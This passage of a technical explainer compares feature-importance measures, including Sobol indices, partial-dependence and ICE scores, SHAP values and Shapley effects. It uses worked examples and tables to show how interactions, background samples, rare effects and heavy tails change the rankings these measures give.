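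The second number of Palar and colleagues is a less reliable sign of interactions. It is 0 for x2, because all the curves of x2 have the same standard deviation, but it is also 0 for x1, which has no interactions. Palar and colleagues point out this ambiguity and add a third quantity, the correlation of each ICE curve with the partial-dependence curve. This correlation reveals curves that run against the average, but it is undefined when the average curve is flat. They therefore ignore it when the partial-dependence score is below 0.5% of the ICE-based score, and treat a ratio that low as itself a warning of strong interactions.

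#### The ICE-based score is never the smaller one

Palar and colleagues prove for several classes of functions that the ICE-based score is at least as large as the partial-dependence score. If f is a function of x_i plus a function of the other inputs, all the ICE curves are parallel and the two scores are equal. If f is a product g(x_i)·h(others), the ICE-based score is the standard deviation of g times the average of |h|, and the partial-dependence score is the standard deviation of g times |average of h|. The ICE-based score is larger whenever h changes sign. In the interaction of the running example, h is x3, which has an average of 0 and an average absolute value of 1.

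Their most general theorem covers any finite sum of such products, which includes every polynomial and therefore the polynomial chaos surrogates they use. For other models, such as multilayer neural networks, they conjecture that the inequality holds.

The conjecture is true. Suppose two ICE curves have standard deviations s and t. The variance of their sum is s² + t² plus twice their covariance, and the covariance is at most s·t, so the standard deviation of the sum is at most s + t. Adding curves one at a time extends the bound to any number of them. Dividing by the number of curves shows that the standard deviation of the average curve is at most the average of the curves' standard deviations. The argument does not depend on the form of f, and it also applies to estimated scores, as long as both come from the same curves and grid.

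#### Why it still differs from the total index

Palar and colleagues explain the difference from the total Sobol index as one of purpose: the ICE-based score describes how the prediction responds to an input in different settings, and the total index attributes variance. The two are nevertheless close relatives. With the other inputs fixed, the variance of the prediction over X_i is the variance of one ICE curve. The numerator of T_i is the average of these variances, whereas the ICE-based score is the average of their square roots. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so for independent inputs

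T_i · Var(f) = (ICE-based importance)² + (variance of the ICE standard deviations)

The ICE-based score therefore lies between the partial-dependence score, √(S_i · Var(f)), and √(T_i · Var(f)). It reaches the upper limit only if all the ICE curves have the same standard deviation, as in the running example. Otherwise the total index gives extra weight to settings in which the input has a very large effect, so it can rank inputs differently from the ICE-based score.

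They do so on the Ishigami function from the previous section, sin x1 + 7·sin² x2 + 0.1·x3⁴·sin x1.

| Input | Partial-dependence importance | ICE-based importance | √(T_i · Var(f)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.78 |
| x2 | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| x3 | 0 | 1.65 | 1.84 |

The ICE-based score ranks x2 first, and the total index ranks x1 first. The standard deviation of an ICE curve of x1 is 0.71 when x3 is 0 and 7.6 when x3 is at either end of its range. The total index averages the squares of these standard deviations, so the few large values dominate it, while the ICE-based score is a plain average that gives them no extra weight. Every ICE curve of x2 has the same standard deviation, so the last two columns are equal for x2.

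The row for x1 also shows that equal curve-based scores do not rule out interactions, although Palar and colleagues interpret them as a sign that an input has none. The two scores of x1 are equal even though x1 interacts strongly with x3, because x3 only stretches the curve of x1 and never flips it. The factor 1 + 0.1·x3⁴ that multiplies sin x1 is never negative, a case that Palar and colleagues' own result for products allows for. The gap between the first-order and total indices of x1 reveals the interaction.

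## SHAP importance as the average size of an input's credit

For each prediction, SHAP divides the difference from the average prediction among the inputs. An input's share is its credit, or SHAP value, which is negative if the input lowers the prediction. The input's SHAP importance is the average absolute value of its credits across predictions. Partial-dependence importance instead averages predictions before measuring their spread, so opposite effects can cancel.

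### The Shapley value

The rule for dividing the credit comes from cooperative game theory. Suppose a singer can earn 100 a night alone, a pianist can earn 200 alone, and the two can earn 500 together. The rule adds the musicians one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in earnings, and averages these credits over the possible orders. If the singer joins first, she adds 100 and the pianist adds 400. If the pianist joins first, he adds 200 and she adds 300. The averages are 200 for her and 300 for him, so each gets their solo earnings plus half of the extra 200 they earn by playing together.

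For d players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)! / d! · ( v(S ∪ i) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every coalition S (a group of players, possibly empty) that does not include i. The worth v(S) is what the coalition earns on its own, and |S| is its number of players. The factor in front is the share of all d! joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three players, this share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one other player, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

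Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule with four properties, which Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list as follows:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the worth of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's credits add up too.
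- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

Some accounts, including that of Herren and colleagues, list only efficiency, symmetry and additivity. Those three properties do not determine a unique split, because an equal split of the total, 250 for each musician, also satisfies them. The null-player property rules out the equal split, which would pay even a musician who contributes nothing.

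Symmetry is also necessary. A rule that always lets the singer join first would give her 100 and the pianist 400, and it satisfies the other three properties. Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley value from a different set of properties. The main one, consistency, requires that an input's credit not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every coalition as before. The fixed-order rule satisfies their properties too, because each player's credit is one of that player's own contributions, so their uniqueness theorem also needs symmetry, which they treat as redundant.

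### From players to inputs

In SHAP the players are the inputs of the model, and the game is a single prediction f(x). The worth of a coalition is the expected prediction when only its members are held at their values in x, minus the average prediction:

v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_rest) ) − f_0

Here x_S denotes the values of the inputs in S, and the average is over the absent inputs, meaning those not in S. An older method, Shapley regression values, retrains the model without the absent inputs, which means training 1,024 models for ten inputs. SHAP uses one trained model and averages over the absent inputs instead.

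For a coalition of one input, v(S) is the height of that input's partial-dependence curve at x, measured from the average prediction. For a larger coalition, v(S) uses the joint partial-dependence function of its inputs. There are two ways to average over the absent inputs, and they give different SHAP values if the inputs are correlated but the same values if they are independent.

In the running example, f = 0.6·x1 + x2·x3, the prediction is 1.6 when all three inputs are +1, and the average prediction is 0. x1 adds 0.6 to every coalition, so its credit is 0.6. x2 adds nothing to a coalition without x3, because x2·x3 then averages to zero, but it adds 1 to a coalition that includes x3. Since x3 joins before x2 in half of all orders, the credit of x2 is 1/2. By the same argument, the credit of x3 is also 1/2, and the three credits add up to 1.6.

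At the point (1, 1, −1) the prediction is −0.4 and the credits are 0.6, −0.5 and −0.5. The value of x2 is the same as before, but its credit has changed sign because x3 has changed. An input's SHAP value can therefore depend on the values of all the inputs it interacts with.

### Why each interaction is shared equally

For independent inputs, the functional ANOVA decomposition gives the SHAP values without a sum over coalitions. Averaging f over the inputs outside a coalition S removes every component that involves any of those inputs, so the worth of S is the sum of the remaining components at the point x.

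Now let the inputs join one at a time. A component f_u, where u is its set of inputs, enters the worth when the last of those inputs joins, and that input gets the whole of it. In a random order, each of the |u| inputs is equally likely to be last. On average, each one gets f_u(x)/|u|, and so

φ_i(x) = Σ f_u(x) / |u|, summed over every set u that contains i

For three inputs,

φ_1 = f_1 + (f_12 + f_13)/2 + f_123/3

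A main effect goes entirely to its own input, and the inputs of an interaction share it equally at every point x. Herren and colleagues reach the same formula by substituting the components into Shapley's weighted sum. They also point out that the equal sharing doesn't depend on independence. Any game splits into one term per coalition, called the coalition's Harsanyi dividend, and the Shapley value always shares each dividend equally among the coalition's members. But the dividends are the components of the functional ANOVA decomposition only when the inputs are independent.

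The formula makes some models easy to explain. In the linear model 1 + 3·x1 − 5·x2, with inputs evenly spread between 0 and 1, the credits are 3·(x1 − 1/2) and −5·(x2 − 1/2). At the point (1, 1) they are 1.5 and −2.5, which add up to the prediction of −1 because the average prediction is 0. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee add the credits to the intercept, here 1, but the total equals the prediction only when the credits are added to the average prediction. For a polynomial chaos surrogate, the formula divides each term equally among the inputs that appear in it.

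### The mean absolute credit

The SHAP importance of input i is the mean absolute SHAP value over the data:

SHAP importance of input i = E( |φ_i(X)| )

The absolute value is necessary because, with independent inputs, every component averages to zero, so the signed credits average to zero for every input.

In the running example, f = a·x1 + x2·x3, the credit of x1 is a·x1, and the credits of x2 and x3 are both x2·x3/2. Each credit has the same size at every point, so SHAP importance is |a| for x1 and 1/2 for x2 and x3. When a = 0.6, x1 ranks first.

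For the Ishigami function from the earlier sections, SHAP importance is 1.88 for x1, 2.23 for x2 and 0.66 for x3. The partial-dependence importance of x3 was zero, but its SHAP importance is not, because x3 receives half of the credit for its interaction with x1.

SHAP importance has the units of the prediction. In a house-price model, a value of 8,000 dollars means that the size of the input's credit, ignoring its sign, averages 8,000 dollars. Users often convert the importances to percentages, as Ferrere and colleagues do for five datasets. This keeps the ranking but removes the units, and the percentages are not shares of variance. In the running example, x1 gets 37.5% of the summed importances but accounts for only 26.5% of the prediction variance.

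#### Why the importances have no fixed total

For a single prediction, the efficiency property guarantees that the credits add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. SHAP importances have no such property, because taking absolute values removes the signs that the sum depends on.

At the point (1, 1, −1) of the running example, the credits 0.6, −0.5 and −0.5 add up to −0.4, but their sizes add up to 1.6. The sizes have the same sum at every other point, so the importances also add up to 1.6. This is larger than both the average distance of a prediction from the mean, which is 1, and the standard deviation of the predictions, which is 1.17.

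The sum also doesn't depend only on the prediction variance. With the same two-valued inputs, the models x1 + x2 and 1.41·x1 both have a variance of 2, but their importances add up to 2 and 1.41. Dividing one importance by the sum therefore gives only a relative size.

#### What the importance hides

The additive model 0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.5·x3 has the same SHAP importances as the running example (0.6, 0.5 and 0.5), although x2 and x3 interact only in the running example. SHAP importance therefore does not show whether an input acts alone or through an interaction, but a plot of x2's credits against its values does. When x2 is +1, its credit is always 0.5 in the additive model, but 0.5 or −0.5 in the running example, depending on x3.

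Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove that SHAP values obscure part of a model's behavior whenever it contains interactions. As a check, they suggest training an additive model, which has no interactions, on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or predictions, SHAP explanations of that data are generally trustworthy. For independent inputs, the first-order Sobol indices already contain this information. The best additive approximation to f is the sum of its main effects, and the share of the variance it explains is the sum of the first-order indices. In the running example this share is only 0.265, so an additive model would fail the check by a wide margin.

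### Shapley effects divide the variance

A similar name belongs to a different measure. In 2014 the statistician Art Owen applied the Shapley value to prediction variance. The players are again the inputs, but the worth of a coalition is now the variance that its members explain together:

v(S) = Var( E(f | X_S) )

Song, Nelson and Staum named the resulting credits Shapley effects in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*. This game does not depend on a particular prediction, so each input has a single credit and there is no need to average over the data.

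For independent inputs, the variance explained by S is the sum of the variances of all components whose inputs all belong to S. The argument about the last input to join applies again, with variances in place of values. After division by the prediction variance,

Sh_i = Σ Var(f_u) / ( |u|·Var(f) ), summed over every set u that contains i

The Shapley effects add up to 1. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation (2026)* notes that this makes them easy to read as percentages .

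The formula also shows why the Shapley effect lies between the two Sobol indices. It includes a fraction 1/|u| of each interaction's variance, while the first-order index includes none of it and the total index all of it. Hence

S_i ≤ Sh_i ≤ T_i

If a model has no interactions among three or more inputs, an input's Shapley effect includes half of the variance share from each of its pairwise interactions, so it is the average of S_i and T_i. For the Ishigami function, the Shapley effects are 0.436, 0.442 and 0.122.

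| Input | SHAP importance | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.6 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.735 |
| x3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.735 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 0.265 | 1 | 1.735 |

In the running example with a = 0.6, shown in the table, SHAP importance ranks x1 first and the Shapley effect ranks it last. Both measures split the interaction x2·x3 equally between x2 and x3, but SHAP splits its value and the Shapley effect splits its variance. The variance of x2·x3 is 1, so the Shapley effect gives each input 1/2, while the half of x2·x3 that SHAP gives each input has a variance of 1/4.

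### A hierarchy of value functions

Both measures use the same formula but differ in their value function, which assigns a value to each coalition of inputs. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) order the common value functions from local to global in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*.

| Value function | Worth of coalition S | What the credits add up to |
|---|---|---|
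| Baseline | f(x_S, b_rest) − f(b) | Change in prediction from one baseline point b to x |
| All-baseline | Average of the baseline worth over many points b | Distance of f(x) from the average prediction |
| Cohort | E(f given X_S = x_S) − f_0 | Distance of f(x) from the average prediction |
| Squared cohort | Square of the cohort worth | Squared distance of f(x) from the average prediction |
| Variance | Var( E(f given X_S) ) | Prediction variance |

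SHAP values use the all-baseline or the cohort worth, which coincide for independent inputs. Shapley effects use the variance worth.

The squared cohort connects single predictions to the variance. Its credits explain one prediction, but their average over the data is exactly the Shapley effect before division by the prediction variance. Borgonovo and colleagues credit this theorem to Mase and colleagues. In the running example, the prediction is either 1.6 or 0.4 away from the average, with equal chance:

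| Distance from the average | Credit of x1 | Credit of x2 | Credit of x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.56 |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.36 |

Dividing the averages by the variance of 1.36 gives the Shapley effects 0.265, 0.368 and 0.368. The averages add up to the variance because the credits keep their signs. SHAP importance has no row in the hierarchy because it takes absolute values after dividing the credit among the inputs.

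Borgonovo and colleagues recommend looking at each input's credit for individual predictions before averaging. In their example of medical insurance premiums, the inputs that matter most for one policyholder can differ from those that matter most for the whole portfolio.

### The background sample

The worth of a coalition is an average over the absent inputs. Software computes this average with a background sample, a set of rows that supply values for those inputs. SHAP importance also needs a set of rows whose predictions are being explained. The two sets can be the same, but analysts often use a smaller background sample to save time.

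Each background row can serve as a baseline by itself. The SHAP value is the average of the baseline credits over all background rows, as Herren and colleagues show. For the running example at (1, 1, 1), the possible background values of x2 and x3 give these credits:

| Background x2, x3 | Credit of x2 | Credit of x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
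| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last of the four cases, both inputs change but their product does not. Whichever input changes first lowers the prediction by 2, and the other raises it by 2, so each input's average credit is 0. No single background row gives the SHAP value of 0.5.

The background sample also determines the average prediction from which the credits are measured. Suppose x2 and x3 are each +1 in three quarters of the background rows, independently of each other. The average prediction is then 0.25, and the credit of x2 at (1, 1, 1) falls from 0.5 to 0.375, although the model and the explained prediction are unchanged. A report of SHAP importance should therefore state which background sample was used.

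A common shortcut replaces the background sample with one row of average input values. This is exact for linear models. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, prove that for independent inputs it is also exact for models that are linear in each input separately, such as the running example. It can be wrong for other models. If f = x² and x is uniformly distributed from −1 to 1, the SHAP value is x² − 1/3, but the shortcut gives x², so the importance comes out as 0.33 instead of 0.26.

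### Computing SHAP values

Exact enumeration evaluates every coalition of inputs. With ten inputs and 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes about 100,000 model predictions (1,024 coalitions × 100 rows). Computing SHAP importance over 1,000 explained rows then takes about 100 million, compared with 12,000 for both sets of Sobol indices in the earlier example. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion coalitions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values (2026)* explains that exact computation is generally feasible for larger problems only when an algorithm can exploit the model's structure. For other models, analysts estimate the values from a sample of coalitions.

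#### Methods for any model

The simplest estimator starts at a random background row and changes the inputs to their values in x one at a time, in a random joining order, recording how much the prediction changes at each step. One pass takes d + 1 predictions and gives one estimate for every input. The averages over many passes approach the SHAP values.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, treats the problem as a linear regression. Each data point is a coalition, described by d indicators that are 1 for its members and 0 for the other inputs. The outcome is the coalition's worth, and the fitted coefficients are the SHAP values. The regression gives a coalition of s inputs the weight

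(d − 1) / ( C(d, s)·s·(d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten inputs, the weight is 0.1 for a coalition of one or nine inputs and 0.0014 for a coalition of five. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution (2026)* explains, the method handles these two as fixed constraints, which make the credits add up to the distance from the average prediction.

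If the regression includes every coalition, its coefficients are the exact SHAP values. The regression is useful in practice because far fewer coalitions are often enough. The standard software starts with the coalitions that contain one input and those that contain all inputs but one. Herren and colleagues show that these 2d coalitions give exact SHAP values if the model has only main effects and pair interactions.

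If a model has no interactions larger than pairs, an input that joins first adds its main effect, and an input that joins last adds its main effect plus all its pair interactions. The average of the two is the main effect plus half of each interaction, which is the SHAP value. With ten inputs, this takes 20 coalitions instead of 1,024. Larger interactions require coalitions of intermediate sizes, and users rarely know in advance whether their model has any. Herren and colleagues suggest first estimating the variances of the low-order components and checking how much of the prediction variance they explain.

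#### Decision trees

TreeSHAP computes SHAP values for ensembles of decision trees by working through the leaves of each tree instead of the coalitions. The standard algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of trees, times the number of leaves, times the square of the depth. For 500 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 1.2 million steps per prediction. The formula does not include the number of inputs.

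*Quadrature-TreeSHAP (2026)* distinguishes two versions by how they treat absent inputs. The background version averages over an explicit background sample. The path-dependent version instead uses counts of training rows stored in the tree. *QuadraSHAP (2026)* describes the path-dependent algorithm, which follows the branch that x takes at a split on an input in the coalition. At a split on an absent input, it takes both branches and weights each by the fraction of training rows that went that way.

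Suppose a tree splits on living area, and 70% of the training houses go to the "small" branch. If living area is absent, the worth is 0.7 times that branch's result plus 0.3 times the other's. With independent inputs and many training rows, these fractions match the input distribution, so the two versions agree closely if the background sample comes from the same data. They can differ when inputs are correlated.

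The background version used to be much slower because it compared every explained row with every background row. With 5,000 explained rows and 1,000 background rows, that is 5 million comparisons per tree. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic (2025)* avoids most of this work by grouping the background rows that meet the same conditions on the way to a leaf. The algorithm handles each group once and multiplies by the number of rows in it.

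#### Gaussian processes

The equal-sharing formula leads to a fast algorithm for functional ANOVA Gaussian processes. These surrogates are sums of main effects and interactions, each averaging to zero over its inputs. The components are therefore known after training, and an input's SHAP value is the sum of f_u(x)/|u| over the components that include it. However, a model with d inputs has 2^d components, so summing them directly is slow when d is large.

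Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, solve this with an algebraic shortcut. Each interaction in such a model is built from products of one-input terms, so the algorithm needs only the sum of all products of a given size, which it can find without listing them. For three numbers p, q and r, for example, the sum of the pair products is

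pq + pr + qr = ( (p + q + r)² − (p² + q² + r²) ) / 2

The right-hand side can be computed from just the sum of the numbers and the sum of their squares. Similar identities exist for larger products, and the number of operations in the whole computation grows with the square of the number of inputs.

In a timing test with 22 inputs, the new algorithm took 0.62 seconds, while direct summation over the components took more than 2,600 seconds. With 25 inputs, direct summation did not finish within five hours. The new algorithm handled 100 inputs in a few seconds.

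The uncertainty of the Gaussian process carries over to the SHAP values. In a model of the energy needs of buildings, Mohammadi and colleagues found two inputs with similar credits for one prediction, but one credit was much more uncertain, which a ranking by size alone would not show. The same algebra gives the Shapley effects of the fitted model exactly.

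## Models without interactions

An additive model has no interactions, so its prediction is a constant plus one function of each input:

f(x) = f_0 + f_1(x1) + … + f_d(xd)

Linear regression is the simplest case, but the functions can have any shape. Neural additive models, for example, train a separate small neural network for each input.

In a model without interactions, S_i equals T_i, and the SHAP value of an input is its main effect, f_i(x_i). *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the SHAP result for linear models with independent inputs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves it for additive models in general.

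For independent inputs, the three measures are therefore three summaries of the same main effect:

| Measure | Value for an additive model |
|---|---|
| First-order and total Sobol index | Var(f_i) / Var(f) |
| Partial-dependence importance | Standard deviation of f_i |
| SHAP importance | Mean absolute value of f_i |

First-order Sobol indices and partial-dependence importance give the same ranking for any model with independent inputs, with or without interactions. SHAP importance also gives that ranking if the main effects all have distributions of the same shape, differing only in scale or direction, because the ratio of a main effect's mean absolute value to its standard deviation is then the same for every input. A linear model meets this condition if its inputs are all uniform or all normal, whatever their ranges and coefficients.

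Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale of its output. If a model of the logarithm of house prices is additive, the same model in dollars is a product of functions, which has interactions. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) describes a similar change for a model that predicts the probability of an event. On the log-odds scale, where the model is linear, the relative SHAP importance of an input depends only on its coefficient times its standard deviation, but the relative importances are different on the probability scale.

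### The linear example

Greenwell and colleagues' model, 1 + 3·x1 − 5·x2 with independent inputs uniform between 0 and 1, meets the condition for full agreement. Each input has a standard deviation of 1/√12, or about 0.289, and an average distance from its mean of 1/4. Multiplying these by the absolute values of the coefficients, 3 and 5, gives the second and third rows of the table.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | Ratio |
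|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol index (first-order and total) | 0.265 | 0.735 | 2.78 |
| Partial-dependence importance | 0.866 | 1.443 | 1.67 |
| SHAP importance | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.67 |

Greenwell and colleagues also estimated the partial-dependence scores from 1,000 simulated rows and got 0.896 and 1.483, although they swapped the two inputs in the text. Both estimates are about 3% too high. The default grid of their pdp package inflates the standard deviation of a uniform input by 3%, which would explain most of the error.

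All three measures rank x2 first, but the ratio between Sobol indices is the square of the ratio under the other two. If one input's effect has a tenth of the standard deviation of another's, its Sobol index is a hundredth as large. An analyst who drops every input with an index below 0.01 may therefore drop one that moves predictions a tenth as much as the leading input.

The SHAP importance of each input is also 13% lower than its partial-dependence importance. This gap gives no information about the model, because the mean absolute value of a uniformly distributed main effect is always 0.866 times its standard deviation.

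### When main effects differ in shape

That factor of 0.866 depends on the shape of the main effect. It is never above 1, and it falls as more of the variance comes from a few large values.

| Distribution of the main effect | Mean absolute value ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Two equally common values | 1 |
| Uniform | 0.866 |
| Normal | 0.798 |
| Exponential | 0.736 |
| Lognormal (logarithm with standard deviation 1) | 0.584 |
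| Two values, one of them in 1% of cases | 0.199 |

SHAP importance is the standard deviation multiplied by this factor, so it can reverse the Sobol ranking of two inputs only if their factors differ by a larger ratio than their standard deviations. Among the first four shapes in the table, the largest factor is 1.36 times the smallest. Two inputs with such shapes therefore have the same order on every measure if one standard deviation is more than 1.36 times the other.

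The relevant shape is that of the main effect, which can differ between inputs with identical distributions. For example, in f = 0.6·x1 + x2³, both inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, but x2³ is close to zero for most values of x2 and large only near the ends of the range.

| Input | Sobol index | Partial-dependence importance | SHAP importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.457 | 0.346 | 0.30 |
| x2 | 0.543 | 0.378 | 0.25 |

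Sobol indices and partial-dependence importance rank x2 first, while SHAP importance ranks x1 first. The gaps are small, and few analysts would base a decision on them.

### A rare input with a large effect

The gaps can be much larger when an input rarely has any effect. Consider

f = 10·B + 2·U

where B is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, and U is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, independently of B. In a house-price model, B might mark the few houses with a private dock.

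The main effect of B is 10·(B − 0.01), which is 9.9 when B is 1 and −0.1 when it is 0. Its variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, and its mean absolute value is 0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.198. The main effect of U is 2·U, with variance 4/12 = 0.333 and mean absolute value 0.5.

| Measure | B | U |
|---|---|---|
| Sobol index (first-order and total) | 0.748 | 0.252 |
| Partial-dependence importance, weighted by frequency | 0.995 | 0.577 |
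| SHAP importance | 0.198 | 0.5 |
| Greenwell and colleagues' rule for categories | 2.5 | 0.577 |

B accounts for three quarters of the prediction variance, but its SHAP importance is less than half that of U. The model has no interactions and the inputs are independent, so the rankings differ only because variance averages squared effects and SHAP importance averages absolute effects. The 1% of cases in which B is 1 contribute 0.98 of B's variance of 0.99, but only 0.099 of its SHAP importance of 0.198. The other half of the SHAP importance comes from the remaining cases, in which B is 0 and its SHAP value is −0.1.

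The two measures also weight the frequency and size of an effect differently. If B instead raised the prediction by 1 unit in 10% of cases, its SHAP importance would be 0.18, almost the same as before, but the variance it contributes would fall from 0.99 to 0.09.

#### How the ranking depends on frequency

An input that adds e to the prediction with probability p contributes a variance of e²·p·(1 − p) and has a SHAP importance of 2·e·p·(1 − p). In the next table, the effect of B stays at 10 and the probability that B is 1 varies. The input U always has a partial-dependence importance of 0.577 and a SHAP importance of 0.5.

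| How often B is 1 | Sobol index of B | Partial-dependence importance of B | SHAP importance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.231 | 0.316 | 0.020 |
| 1% | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.198 |
| 5% | 0.934 | 2.18 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.987 | 5 | 5 |

All three measures put U first if B is 1 in less than about 0.33% of cases, and all three put B first above about 2.6%. Between these frequencies, the measures disagree. The Sobol ranking depends on whether a rare event happens in 0.3% or 0.4% of cases, and analysts often do not know the frequency that precisely. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) describes earlier work in which changing the distributions of single inputs changed the order of their indices, and tests how much the indices change when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong.

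Sampling adds uncertainty. In a sample of 1,000 rows, B is usually 1 in 4 to 17 of them, and the Sobol index computed from those frequencies ranges from 0.54 to 0.83. B and U keep the same order across that range, but the index is too uncertain to report to two decimals. In a sample of 100 rows, there is a 37% chance that B is never 1, and every measure of its influence is then zero.

#### The categorical rule and other repairs

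Greenwell and colleagues' rule for categorical inputs ignores frequency, so B scores 2.5 at every frequency in the table. With B at 1%, the rule happens to agree with the Sobol ranking, but it scores B more than four times as high as U when the standard deviations differ by a factor of 1.7. At 0.1%, B still scores 2.5, so the rule wrongly ranks it above U.

Greenwell and colleagues were concerned that outliers can cause large swings in the curve, and suggested replacing the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median. This would make matters worse for B. Its median absolute deviation is 0 when weighted by frequency, because B is 0 in 99% of cases, but 5 over its two distinct values. U scores 0.5 when weighted by frequency. The formula doesn't specify whether to weight by frequency, so B could rank either last or far ahead.

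### What developers see in practice

Real data often contain rare inputs of this kind. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year. Capital loss, which is extremely high for a few people, ranked eighth by mean absolute SHAP value but second by the range of its SHAP values. Their model is a classifier and may contain interactions, so this example shows only how much an input's rank can depend on how the same SHAP values are summarized.

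A mean absolute SHAP value still gives some weight to rare effects. Capital gain ranked third, with a mean of 0.73 against 0.43 for hours worked per week, even though it was among the three largest SHAP values for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Ranking inputs by how often they are among the top three would put hours worked above capital gain.

All ten developers whom Okeson and colleagues interviewed used the mean absolute ranking in their work, and some knew that it underrates inputs with rare but large effects. The documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot* describes the same limitation and suggests ordering by the maximum absolute value as an alternative. In the example above, the maximum is 9.9 for B and 1 for U, but a single extreme row can determine a maximum. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) recommends plotting the SHAP values of every row, which shows the size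 of an effect separately from how often it occurs.

Developers of packages for additive models make this choice for the user. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes how the developers of neural additive models score an input by the mean absolute value of its centred function, while those of GAMI-Net, a similar kind of network, use the function's variance. With the same fitted functions for B and U, the mean absolute value would rank U higher and the variance would rank B higher.

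InterpretML's *Group Importances* analyzes a model of diabetes progression that is almost additive, with only a few weak pairwise interactions. The patient's sex ranks fourth of ten inputs by mean absolute contribution, the library's default score, at 10.4, but seventh by range, the highest contribution minus the lowest, at 20.8. Sex has two nearly equally common values, so its default score must be almost exactly half its range. The blood measurement s3 has a default score of 7.3 and a range of 53.1, so its largest effects are confined to relatively few patients.

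### Heavy-tailed inputs

An input with a long tail, such as income, behaves like a milder version of B. Suppose f = L + 5.5·U, where L is lognormal (its logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and U is now uniform between 0 and 1. L accounts for 65% of the prediction variance, but its SHAP importance is 1.26, lower than U's 1.38. The highest 1% of values of L contribute almost half of its variance but only 11% of its SHAP importance.

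The tail also makes the indices hard to estimate. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) tests an input with no influence on a very skewed output. In small samples, a few extreme outputs skewed the distribution of the estimated index towards high values. For the most skewed output, this effect became mild only at 100,000 samples.

In the extreme case, L has a finite mean but infinite variance. This happens if L follows a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent between 1 and 2, as some models of wealth assume. A linear model then has no Sobol indices, and the index of L estimated from data approaches 1 as the sample grows, regardless of the other inputs. SHAP importance remains finite. Tree ensembles avoid the problem because their predictions stay constant beyond the last split, so their main effects are bounded.

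The Python library Alibi lets users exclude the extreme percentiles of an input when computing partial-dependence importance, on the grounds that the curve is less reliable where data are sparse. For L, this also excludes the region that produces most of its variance.

Sobol indices can also be checked against measures that compare whole distributions of the output. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) reports that Sobol indices rank wind speed far above humidity, while two distribution-based measures rank humidity first and a third puts wind speed only moderately ahead. Fixing the wind speed removes the output's heavy tail and most of its variance, so the Sobol index attributes nearly all of the uncertainty to wind speed.

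## How interactions change the ranking

In a model without interactions, the measures can disagree only because main effects differ in shape. Interactions add another source of disagreement, because the measures differ in how much of an interaction they count towards each input involved. Partial-dependence importance counts none of it, the total Sobol index counts all of it, and the measures built on the Shapley formula count a fraction. If the inputs are independent, that fraction depends only on how many inputs the interaction involves.

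### What fraction of an interaction each measure counts

Let f_u be an interaction with variance V_u among k independent inputs, including input i. The first-order index and the partial-dependence importance of i measure only its main effect, so they exclude V_u, while its total index includes all of V_u.

The SHAP value of i contains f_u/k, and a quantity divided by k has 1/k² of its original variance. The components are uncorrelated, so squaring the SHAP value and averaging over the inputs gives

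E(φ_i²) = Σ V_u / |u|², summed over every set u that contains i

The Shapley effect divides the interaction's variance V_u, rather than the interaction itself, equally among the k inputs involved, so each input's share is V_u/k. For a main effect, k is 1 and all four fractions are 1.

| Inputs in the component | First-order index and squared partial-dependence importance | Mean squared SHAP value | Shapley effect | Total index |
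|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1 |
| k | 0 | 1/k² | 1/k | 1 |

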